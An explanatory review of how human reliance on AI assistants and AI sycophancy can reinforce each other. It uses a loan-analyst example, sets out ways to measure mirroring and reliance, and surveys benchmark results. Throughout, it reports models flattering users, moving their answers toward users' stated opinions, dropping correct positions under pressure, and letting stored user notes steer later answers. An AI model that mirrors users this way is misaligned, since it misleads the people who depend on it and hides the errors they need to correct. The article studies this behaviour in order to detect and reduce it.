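# Feedback Loops Between Human Trust and AI Output Quality

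## The loop and its two links

Many people now make decisions with the help of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Over time, a person may depend on the system more and check its output less. The system may also adapt to the person, until much of its output restates the person's own view in better prose. If each change strengthens the other, they form a feedback loop, and the person and the AI can both become more confident while their decisions get worse. Psychologists studied the human half of this loop in operators of automated equipment long before chatbots existed. Much recent writing on the whole loop starts from reports of users whose delusions deepened over long conversations, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines. The loop could also occur in ordinary office work, where it would be harder to notice.

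Suppose an analyst is judging whether a retailer can repay a loan. She tells an AI assistant that she thinks the company is sound, and pastes in the latest accounts and a news story about suppliers demanding cash up front. The assistant agrees with her and gives the supplier story one sentence. She checks the draft against the accounts, finds no mistakes and sends it on. For the next quarter's review, she pastes in her earlier memo and the new headline figures, but doesn't look for news because she found no mistakes in the last draft. The assistant now has her conclusion, its own earlier agreement and very little evidence against it. Its second draft is more confident than the first. By the fourth review, she reads only the summary. Every draft has matched her opinion, and she sincerely believes the assistant has proved reliable. The loan isn't due for two years, and until then she can't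 tell from the exchange whether she is right.

### Terms

*Trust* is an attitude, the person's belief that an AI system is dependable. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition ties it to situations where a person is uncertain and has something to lose, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts that definition for explainable AI. *Reliance* is behaviour, how often a person adopts the AI's answer, especially when it differs from their own. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out why disagreement matters: a simple count of accepted answers doesn't separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it.

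Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect what people do. An analyst with a deadline in twenty minutes may send a draft she distrusts, and a colleague who admires the assistant may still recompute every ratio because he would lose his job over a mistake. People can also trust a system without properly assessing its advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the example of someone who puts high trust in a system that aligns with them. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies of "trust", one of which counted how often people followed a machine's predictions while the other used a survey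 scale. A report that trust rose may therefore mean that people followed the machine more often or that they said they trusted it more.

*Mirroring* is when the AI shifts its answer towards what the user has said or seems to want, regardless of the truth. Researchers usually call this *sycophancy*, a term that also covers flattery that leaves the substance of an answer unchanged. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead treats sycophancy as excessive mirroring. Agreement alone doesn't establish mirroring, since an assistant may call accounts sound because they are. The assistant is mirroring if it would not have called them sound had the analyst said the opposite.

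Mirroring doesn't require a false sentence either. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sycophantic reply may be factually accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists forms that include leaving out an uncomfortable caveat and matching the user's level of certainty when the evidence warrants a different one. The single sentence on the suppliers could be an example of leaving out a caveat. This makes reliance hard to see from outside, because an assistant that mirrors well seldom disagrees with its user, and observers have few chances to see her give way. Her reliance shows in the figures and omissions she has stopped checking.

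*Joint accuracy* is how often the person and AI together reach the right final decision. *Outcome feedback* is information from a source other than the person or the AI about whether a decision was right, such as whether a loan was repaid or defaulted on. It does not include a second opinion from the same assistant.

### The user link and the model link

The *user link* is the half of the loop in which the AI's behaviour changes the person's reliance on it. Most of the evidence for this link concerns trust. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) expressed more confidence in a sycophantic model's capability and integrity, and were more willing to use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which people who talked with an agreeable model became more extreme and more certain in their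 attitudes, and rated that model as *less* biased. These attitudes and intentions make greater reliance likely, but they do not show that anyone adopted a wrong answer because of it.

Flattery can also lower trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) includes posts from users who concluded that a chatbot that validates any position gives worthless feedback, and who stopped trusting its evaluations. Only about 1.3% of the discussions raised this problem, but people chose what to write about, so the figure is weak evidence of how many users notice it. Du and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same flattering reply can make one person rely on a chatbot more and another less. People who judge a reply by shortcuts, such as whether it sounds authoritative or fits what they already believed, tend to accept it, while those who compare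 it with their own experience or an outside source are more likely to grow suspicious.

In the other half of the loop, the *model link*, the person's behaviour changes the AI's mirroring. The analyst changes it by what she leaves out of her requests. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens with beliefs. Once the chatbot has reinforced a conviction, the conviction goes back into the conversation as context and influences the next reply.

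A loop needs both links. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, express this as a = a_e · a_f, where a is the strength of the feedback, a_e is how strongly the assistant echoes the user's current belief, and a_f is how strongly the user responds to flattery. Because the two are multiplied, there is no loop if either is zero. Their model tracks belief and the analyst's case is about reliance, but the same logic applies. If the assistant mirrors her more and more but she keeps checking every draft as before, she gets useless advice and loses some time. If she relies more on an assistant whose mirroring never changes, her decisions may settle at a worse level, which is a real loss but does not reinforce itself.

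Dohnány and colleagues tried to study both links in one experiment. In more than 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, one copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side drove paranoia on the other. Because a language model stood in for the human, the result is much better evidence about the model link than about the user link.

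### Three time scales for the model link

Within a single conversation, mirroring can build up in minutes. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models in five-turn exchanges in which the user's side held a fixed position for or against a claim. In 44% of those exchanges, the model started with a different verdict and ended up agreeing with the user's side. Measuring drift can understate the problem, because under indirect questioning the models often conceded the user's arguments in the first turn and could shift little after that. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, SycEval, for the finding that once a model yields to a user, the agreement often persists through later turns. Starting a new conversation removes this build-up if nothing carries over.

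Many assistants now keep notes on their users. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as the failure in which a stored belief or trait steers the answer to a question that called for a neutral, factual reply. In an example from *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent writes the preference into its profile of the user. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

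Across sixteen models and two agent frameworks, later answers still relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. The agents decided what to save, so part of that gap could come from runs in which the agent already favoured the claim. But when Mao and colleagues strongly instructed one model not to save, failures fell to the level of runs with no saved note, which makes the note itself a likely cause. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note also stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it, so an analyst's hunch could later be treated as established fact.

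The strength of this link varies widely between models. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how using them as context changed models' replies to requests for personal advice. A memory profile of the user raised overly agreeable answers by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change in GPT 5.1. Newer models also do better in Mao and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.5 failed in 71% of runs on one framework and 53% on the other, while its successor, GPT-6-Sol, failed in 15% and 13%. Even in the later generations, though, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate. Results from older models are a poor guide to newer ones, so anyone judging a particular case has to test the product in use.

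The slowest route is retraining. Developers tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies to adjust the model. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) attributes sycophancy to this process, because users often give good ratings to replies they find agreeable. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings which reward affirmation lead models to confuse emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs, and cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem is not rare. Unlike the faster routes, retraining lets some users' approval affect the replies that others get. One analyst's approval hardly changes a model that millions use, but the approval of many users does, so a careful checker can end up with an assistant shaped by people who didn't check.

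The evidence above shows that what users say and reward can increase mirroring. For reliance and mirroring to form a loop, relying more on the model must itself lead to more mirroring. That is plausible, since someone who has stopped checking supplies less contrary material, corrects fewer saved notes and approves more replies on sight. But none of these experiments varied how much the user relied on the model.

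### Two accounts of rising reliance

Suppose an employer finds that staff accept the assistant's answers far more often than they did a year ago. One possible explanation is a *vicious circle*, in which reliance and mirroring increase each other while joint accuracy falls. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" of this sort, in which a system that fits its user's preferences wins trust, trust leads to heavy use, and heavy use holds the user to the preferences the system learned earlier. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to leave because it hides the mismatch that would otherwise prompt the user to correct course.

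The other account is *ordinary learning*, in which reliance moves towards the level that the AI's real accuracy warrants. If the assistant is good and the staff began as sceptics, their reliance should rise. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this calibration as developing over repeated use and depending on meaningful feedback about performance. A re-analysis of 74 studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), also identifies outcome feedback, together with explanations from the AI, as a promising way to improve the joint performance of people and AI. The analyst with the two-year loan has no such feedback.

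She may still be reasoning well, and this is where the two accounts overlap. Agreement is a sensible way to judge an adviser for someone who never sees outcomes. On questions with two possible answers, if a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). As long as the person does better than chance, a more accurate adviser will agree with them more often. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) confirmed that people can use agreement in this way. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from virtual advisers, and could tell better advisers from worse ones even when nobody told them the right answers. Their trust became distorted when the advisers' errors were correlated with their own.

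Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, designed two advisers that show how far the inference can go wrong. Their participants were right about 71% of the time. One adviser was correct on 80% of trials, and so agreed with them on 62.6%. The other agreed with them on 80% of trials, regardless of whether they were right, and so was correct on 62.6%. Anyone ranking the two by agreement would prefer the less accurate one. The formula also implies that even a perfect independent adviser can agree with a person only as often as that person is right, here 71% of the time, so agreement on 80% means that the adviser's answers depend on the person's. People can notice this only if they know their own accuracy, and they mostly don't when they can't see outcomes.

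When participants chose between two such advisers without feedback, they showed no consistent preference, and individuals differed widely. In a version of the comparison that used historical dates and told participants the answers, they picked the accurate adviser 83% of the time. Treating agreement as a sign of competence can therefore be ordinary learning at one point and part of a vicious circle later. While the assistant judges independently, its agreement is evidence of competence, and the analyst is right to rely on it more. Once it has begun to mirror her, she can keep drawing the same inference from its agreement and be wrong.

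### What counts as getting worse

A claim that a person and an AI are "deciding worse" needs a baseline, and three are in use. Suppose the analyst alone gets 70% of loan decisions right, the assistant alone gets 85%, and together they got 82% last year and 78% this year. This year the pair did worse than the assistant alone, better than the analyst alone, and worse than it did last year.

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses *human augmentation* for a pair that outperforms the person alone, and *human-AI synergy* for a pair that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Pairs commonly achieve augmentation but not synergy. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested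 the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever partner was better alone. These averages mix accuracy with other measures, such as speed and creative quality, and results varied widely between studies. Still, pairs do worse than the AI alone so often that this result isn't evidence of a loop. It shows that the pair is wasting some of the AI's ability, and it may have been doing so from the first day.

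It is more serious when a person and an AI together do worse than the person alone, because removing the AI would then improve decisions. This too can happen without a loop, for instance if a weak system persuades people from the start. A vicious circle would make the pair's performance decline over time, so the most direct test is to compare the pair with its own past. Even then, a decline could have other causes, since this year's loans may be harder or the vendor may have replaced the model.

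The other baselines can shift too. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that long reliance may erode people's skills. If the analyst's solo score has slipped from 70% to 62%, a pair scoring 78% will look more helpful than ever even though its decisions have become worse. The AI's solo score should come from runs in which the assistant sees the accounts but not the analyst's opinion of them, since otherwise the baseline already includes the mirroring.

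## Measuring how far the model follows the user

The basic test for mirroring is to ask the assistant the same question several times, changing only the opinion that the user states, and to measure how far the answer moves. Suppose the assistant reads a retailer's accounts and, with no opinion from the analyst, puts the chance of repayment at 50%. In a new conversation with the same accounts, she adds that she would put it at 70%, and the assistant answers 58%. Her figure was 20 points above its unprompted answer and it moved 8 points, so it went 40% of the way towards her:

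(58 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.4

A score of 0 means her opinion made no difference, and 1 means the assistant adopted it. She should also try a low figure such as 30%. If the assistant then answers 42%, it follows her equally in both directions, and she can calculate the same score from the two runs in which she gave an opinion, without the unprompted one: (58 − 42) / (70 − 30) = 0.4. If it stays at 50%, it follows her only when she is optimistic, which the first test alone would not have shown.

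Each run needs a new conversation with memory switched off, or an opinion from one run may carry over into the next. Many real answers are verdicts rather than percentages, and for these the measure is how much the frequency of a verdict changes with the user's stated opinion. If the assistant calls a company sound in 18 of 20 runs when the user says it is sound, and in 9 of 20 when the user says the opposite, the gap is 45 percentage points. With only 20 runs for each opinion, a gap of less than about 30 points could easily be chance.

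Testing many questions is also better than repeating one. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials in which a user put a false medical claim to one of five open-weight models. Sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for an especially prone question as for an average one, and 5.6 times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average one. The analyst may therefore learn more from testing a model on five of her own loan files than from a published ranking.

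### Other reasons an answer moves

The number itself can shift an estimate, whoever it comes from, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes experiments in which numbers unrelated to the question moved language models' estimates. One control is to put a 70 in the prompt as something irrelevant, such as a page count. If that alone moves the assistant's estimate from 50% to 53%, anchoring could account for 3 of the 8 points.

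The analyst's opinion may also be evidence. If she has visited the stores and found them full, she knows something the accounts don't show, and a good assistant should change its estimate. If she formed her view from the same accounts, her opinion adds little. The test should therefore use "I think it's sound" in one run and the store visits in another. It should also include correct opinions, because an assistant that moves equally far towards true and false ones isn't telling them apart. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) examines both correct and incorrect user beliefs because following a correct one may be proper updating.

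*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares three prompts to separate the effect of an opinion from the added effect of the user holding it. The first contains no opinion, the second says that an unnamed person expects a certain outcome, and the third says that "I" expect it. If the assistant's estimate moves to 55% when a stranger is said to estimate 70%, and to 58% when the analyst gives 70% as her own estimate, the extra 3 points come from her being the user. This comparison may understate mirroring, since quoting only one stranger can hint at what the user believes.

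Their second measure needs no right answers, which suits a loan that won't come due for two years. They ask the model for its own probabilities and use Bayes' rule to work out what it should conclude from a piece of evidence. Suppose the assistant puts repayment at 50% before it sees the story about suppliers demanding cash. It also estimates that such stories appear about 20% of companies that repay and 60% of those that default. By its own figures, the chance of repayment after the story is

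(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25

If the model estimates a 25% chance of repayment when the user gives no opinion and 45% when she says she expects repayment, her opinion has shifted its estimate by 20 percentage points. Atwell and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of how conversations would end and to moral and cultural judgments, and found shifts towards the user's view across several models. These shifts usually increased the error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but in models that underreacted, they sometimes happened to bring the answer closer to the Bayesian one.

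A model may also give in to the user because it had no firm answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked a model each question 50 or 100 times to see whether its answer varied, then suggested a wrong alternative. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when its answers had all been the same and 21.9% of the time when they had varied. The averages for seven models were 10.1% and 37.6%. The distinction matters to a developer because better knowledge would fix the switching when answers varied, but not when they were all the same. It helps the analyst less, since in both cases the assistant's agreement gives her little information beyond what she told it.

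### Numerical and verbal sycophancy

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that studies AI as an adviser on economic decisions and separates two kinds of sycophancy. In *numerical sycophancy*, the model departs from the facts to bring its answer closer to the user's belief. *Verbal sycophancy* is flattery, reassurance and tone. An assistant that praises the analyst's sharp instincts but keeps its estimate at 50% shows only the verbal kind. One that changes its estimate to 58% without comment shows the numerical kind, which is a form of mirroring. In an experiment still in progress, the researchers are varying both kinds and, separately, how people interact with the AI, to see how each affects people's decisions.

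Much of an assistant's work for an analyst involves choosing which arguments to include. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) counted the arguments a model gave across a wide range of decision tasks and found 63% more for the user's initial leaning than against it. The advice still brought people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although one-sided arguments might be expected to push them apart. Counting the arguments that support the user's leaning is therefore a reasonable measure of the model's behaviour but a poor measure of the harm it does. They also report that this level of sycophancy is typical of leading models and isn't rising over time.

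### Current rates

Recent tests of how often models abandon correct positions have found rates from almost zero to 97%. The highest rates come from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, September 2026). A language model played a user who was wrong, never conceded and made a new argument on every turn for up to 25 turns. The model being tested failed if it asserted the user's false belief as its own. One set of 100 questions contained false factual premises and another contained stereotypes.

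| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For each model, the false-premise figures include two to eight questions on which it never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own scores deserve some caution.

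Few analysts argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, and tests that apply less pressure give much lower rates. In the medical trials, which Ping and colleagues published in August 2026, models endorsed the false claim in 2.5% of responses when the user stated it in the opening message. They gave up a correct answer in 7.0% of cases when the user objected afterwards. The second figure ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It isn't settled which condition produces more sycophancy, since the older benchmark SycEval used questions from the same collection and found more when the claim came first. In Guo and colleagues' May 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 accepted a wrong suggestion in 7.1% of economics questions, 11.5% of medical treatment questions, 17.1% of diagnoses and 20.4% of business questions.

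*The Price of Agreement* (2026), the paper closest to the analyst's work, tests AI agents on financial tasks. It defines sycophancy as mistakes an agent would not have made without information about the user. When the user contradicted the correct answer, performance fell by a small to modest amount.

### Why benchmarks rank the same model differently

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" to describe very different behaviours. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, two benchmarks that measure different behaviours. SycEval tests whether a model changes a factual answer when the user objects. ELEPHANT measures validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing in responses to open-ended requests for advice.

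Both benchmarks can also count good behaviour as failure. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval labels any changed answer as sycophantic, even when the change is justified, and that ELEPHANT can penalise warranted warmth. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, SycEval recorded sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

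Ye and colleagues sorted the papers by behaviour, counting some more than once. Forty-four examined open agreement with a factual or logical error, 11 examined answers that pass over such an error without correcting it, and 16 examined framing, hedging or selective evidence that favours a user's opinion. The assistant that gave the supplier story one sentence belongs with these subtler cases, so a low score on the most common kind of test is weak evidence that it isn't sycophantic. In a survey that accompanied the review, 94.3% of 106 experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy, especially when the model softened its feedback to spare the user's feelings.

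Scores also vary within a single family of models, by type of request and by generation, so one score for the whole family would obscure both differences. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini, collected between October 2025 and January 2026, on a scale from 1 (neutral or properly resistant) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). Without added safety instructions, responses to prompts that demanded praise for the user's intellect or abilities averaged 3.27. The average was 2.29 for prompts with faulty logic, 1.98 for false claims backed by supposed authority, and 1.72 for requests for help with unethical plans. Gemini 2.5 did worst, averaging 2.64 across all prompts, compared with 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 and 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

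The audit also shows that a pass-or-fail test can miss sycophancy in a refusal. In nearly a fifth of responses, the judge recorded a refusal but still gave a sycophancy score of 3 or more. When one user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office, the model declined to endorse the claim but praised the spirit of the protest. The scores are less certain than the sample size suggests, because the judge was one of the Gemini models under audit and the five human raters who checked it were Keough, three family members and one other acquaintance. Their results support the broad ordering of request types better than the exact values.

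### Does mirroring grow as the model learns about the user?

All these rates are averages over users, but a feedback loop requires mirroring to increase as the relationship develops. A model with a low rate can still change a lot when it has context about the user. In the personal-advice experiment by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile affected Gemini 2.5 Pro most, yet without context that model had the lowest rate of overly agreeable answers, at 30%. GPT 5.1, which didn't change significantly, started at 41%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score best on a benchmark without context, although its behaviour is the kind that could feed a loop.

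The strongest evidence that models come to follow the user more concerns stored information about that user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while someone else's profile made little difference. Agreement rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when 32,000 tokens of other text (a token is a word or part of one) separated the profile from the question. Because the profiles were synthetic, the figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often such agreement occurs in daily use.

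Memory systems can have a much larger effect. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question. Given the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong option on 5.7% of the moral questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The rate rose to 41.2% when the commercial memory system Mem0 had reduced the conversation to a few notes. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

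Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the notes, which keep the user's belief but omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, it made little difference whether the assistant had supported the misconception or criticised it (43.7% against 42.1% on moral questions). The same systems helped when the user was right, turning 72–87% of wrong moral answers into correct ones. A stored belief thus strongly influences answers whether or not it is true, which is another reason to include true beliefs in the opinion-shift test.

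Models sometimes follow users more closely because they know them better, but not always. Jain and colleagues also asked participants how closely the model's political explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model had accurately inferred those views from two weeks of conversation. But they found no significant relation between overly agreeable personal advice and how well the model understood the participant's personality. Some models became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

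### Does it grow with length, confidence or trust?

Tang and colleagues' measure is cumulative and can't fall, so its rise between 5 and 25 turns doesn't by itself show that mirroring grows. The failure rate among conversations in which the model has not yet given way is more informative. On false premises, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 42 of 100 conversations within five turns, in 20 of the remaining 58 over the next five, and in 2 of the remaining 28 over the last five. The rate per block fell from 42% to 7%. The weakest answers would have failed first, so this doesn't show that the model became more resistant. But a high total after 25 turns can result from many chances to fail, even if the model becomes no more likely to give way.

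Context length alone has no consistent effect on sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations raised overly agreeable advice by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The content of the user's messages seems to matter more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, opinions repeated over several rounds produced more sycophancy than an opinion stated once. None of these studies followed the same users as their histories grew.

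Models usually agree more with users who sound more confident. Guo and colleagues tested a neutral suggestion, one worded as "I believe the correct answer is...", and one attributed to a senior expert. Models generally yielded more at each step, although the last step added expertise as well as confidence. Ping and colleagues found that claiming to be a physician raised the odds of the model abandoning a correct answer to 2.62 times those for a layperson. Forcefulness can also reduce agreement. Invented sources made models more likely to accept a false claim in an opening message but less likely to accept one raised after they had answered.

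The effect of trust is harder to assess because these experiments vary what users say, who they claim to be and what the model remembers, but never how much users trust it. The nearest measure is openness to disagreement. The 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled little openness, and with 14.0% of messages from very open ones. The messages differed in other ways too, so openness may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of the gap, users' confidence in their own opinions could increase mirroring by discouraging correction, while trust in the assistant could reduce mirroring by making users more open to correction.

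Bensal and colleagues similarly found that when the assistant criticised a misconception and the user admitted the mistake, later sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Trust could therefore protect against a feedback loop, but only if the assistant objects to the user's mistakes. The analyst's assistant never objected, so she had no correction to accept.

A trusting user might still increase mirroring by seeming to want approval. *Social Priors* (2026) compared a model's stated assumptions about users with its replies to 300 requests for advice. The more it assumed that someone wanted emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be, though the correlation was a modest 0.31. These assumptions may also have little to do with how much the user trusts the model.

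## Measuring whether reliance follows agreement or accuracy

Reliance is easiest to measure when people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The analyst could take 100 old loan files whose outcomes the bank already knows, write down a verdict on each, read the assistant's verdict and then give her final one. Only the files where her first verdict differs from the assistant's are of much use for measuring her reliance. Among these, she needs to count *correct switches*, where she replaces her wrong answer with the assistant's right one, separately from *incorrect switches*, where she replaces her right answer with the assistant's wrong one.

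Suppose her first answer is right on 70 files and the assistant's on 85. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 5, which leaves 25 files where only the assistant is right and 10 where only she is. If she switches on 21 of those 35 files, she follows the assistant in 60% of disagreements, but her final accuracy depends on which 21 she picks:

| How she switches | Correct switches | Incorrect switches | Final answers right |
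|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when the assistant is right | 20 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 89 |
| Equally often either way | 15 of 25 | 6 of 10 | 79 |
| Mostly when the assistant is wrong | 12 of 25 | 9 of 10 | 73 |

For estimates, the measure is how far she moves toward the assistant's answer. If she first estimates a 70% chance of repayment, the assistant estimates 40%, and she settles on 55%, she has moved half the way: (70 − 55) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. This is the opinion-shift score from the mirroring test with the roles reversed. She should average moves toward the truth separately from moves away from it.

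The assistant must not see her first answer, because a mirroring assistant would repeat it and leave few disagreements in which she could switch. Ordinary usage logs have the same weakness, since more mirroring means fewer disagreements and a higher acceptance rate, even if she is no more willing than before to accept the assistant's answer over her own. The test can also understate her everyday reliance, since writing down a verdict makes her think about a file she might otherwise have skimmed.

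Agreement and accuracy usually go together, so a test of which one reliance follows has to separate them. A bank could give some staff an accurate assistant that often contradicts them and others a less accurate one that usually agrees, like the two advisers that Jaquiery and Yeung designed. After a few weeks, everyone would judge the same set of cases in which the assistant disagreed with them. If the staff with the agreeable assistant switched to its answer more often, reliance would have followed agreement. None of the chatbot experiments below went this far, so they answer the question only in part.

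### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Much of the evidence on agreeable chatbots comes from questionnaires, which are quicker than counting how often users switch to the chatbot's answer. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain why questionnaire responses can mislead. Beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to turn it on.

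People also follow systems they distrust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 50 people answer factual questions with a version of ChatGPT instructed to agree with them. Among those who never learned the correct answers, 16 used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions. Fifteen of the 16 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, so a survey would have classed them as sceptics even though a usage log would have shown them relying on it.

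### What operators of automated plants could observe

Psychologists studying industrial automation could observe when people handed control to a machine and when they took it back. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant, choosing between automatic and manual control while faults occurred. They used time-series analysis to describe how trust changed. According to Lee and See, trust in that experiment didn't fully recover even when the automation became more reliable again. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports four experiments on the same kind of plant that also tracked operators' confidence in their own manual control. People can rely on a machine because they trust it or because they doubt themselves, so a rise in reliance doesn't establish a rise in trust.

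Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into equations. When operators can observe the automation, their belief about its capability moves part of the way towards the truth at each step, and trust then moves part of the way towards the belief. Leaving out random noise:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / b

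new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief

Here *b* is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a less clear one, while *s* sets how quickly trust responds. Gao and Lee used *s* = 0.5. They set *b* at 2 for operators who heard sounds linked to the state of the plant and at 10 for those who heard only irrelevant noise from it. If the automation's capability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, trust falls over three steps from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and then 0.45 with a perfectly clear display, but only to 0.72 with *b* = 10.

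In Gao and Lee's model, an operator switches to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and returns to automatic control only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. This adds a further delay and matches the behavior of the 24 participants, who tended to spend a whole four-minute trial in one mode. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. Because Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data, this result shows that the model can describe the experiment but is weaker evidence that it would predict a new one.

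Whether operators rely on automation also limits what they can learn. Someone who switches off an automatic pump controller can't see how well it would have done, and in the model their belief about its performance drifts back towards where it started. Someone who leaves it on learns nothing new about their own manual skill. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can watch how a radar display performs even when they don't accept its information.

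High trust can also limit the information operators get. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Lee and See conclude that trust may keep growing despite occasional faults, because the operator isn't looking when the faults happen. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

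The analyst can read the assistant's draft whether or not she uses it, as with the radar, but reading it doesn't show her whether the loan will be repaid. An operator in the simulated plant could burn the juice within minutes, while a bad loan can take up to two years to show. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator with no information about the assistant's capability would fall back on a first impression. The analyst's trust rises instead because she treats agreement as information, which their model doesn't account for.

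### Agreement and trust in personal advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement affects trust. They first gave 11 models, all available by mid-2025, more than 11,000 requests and statements about personal matters. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the 2,000 cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

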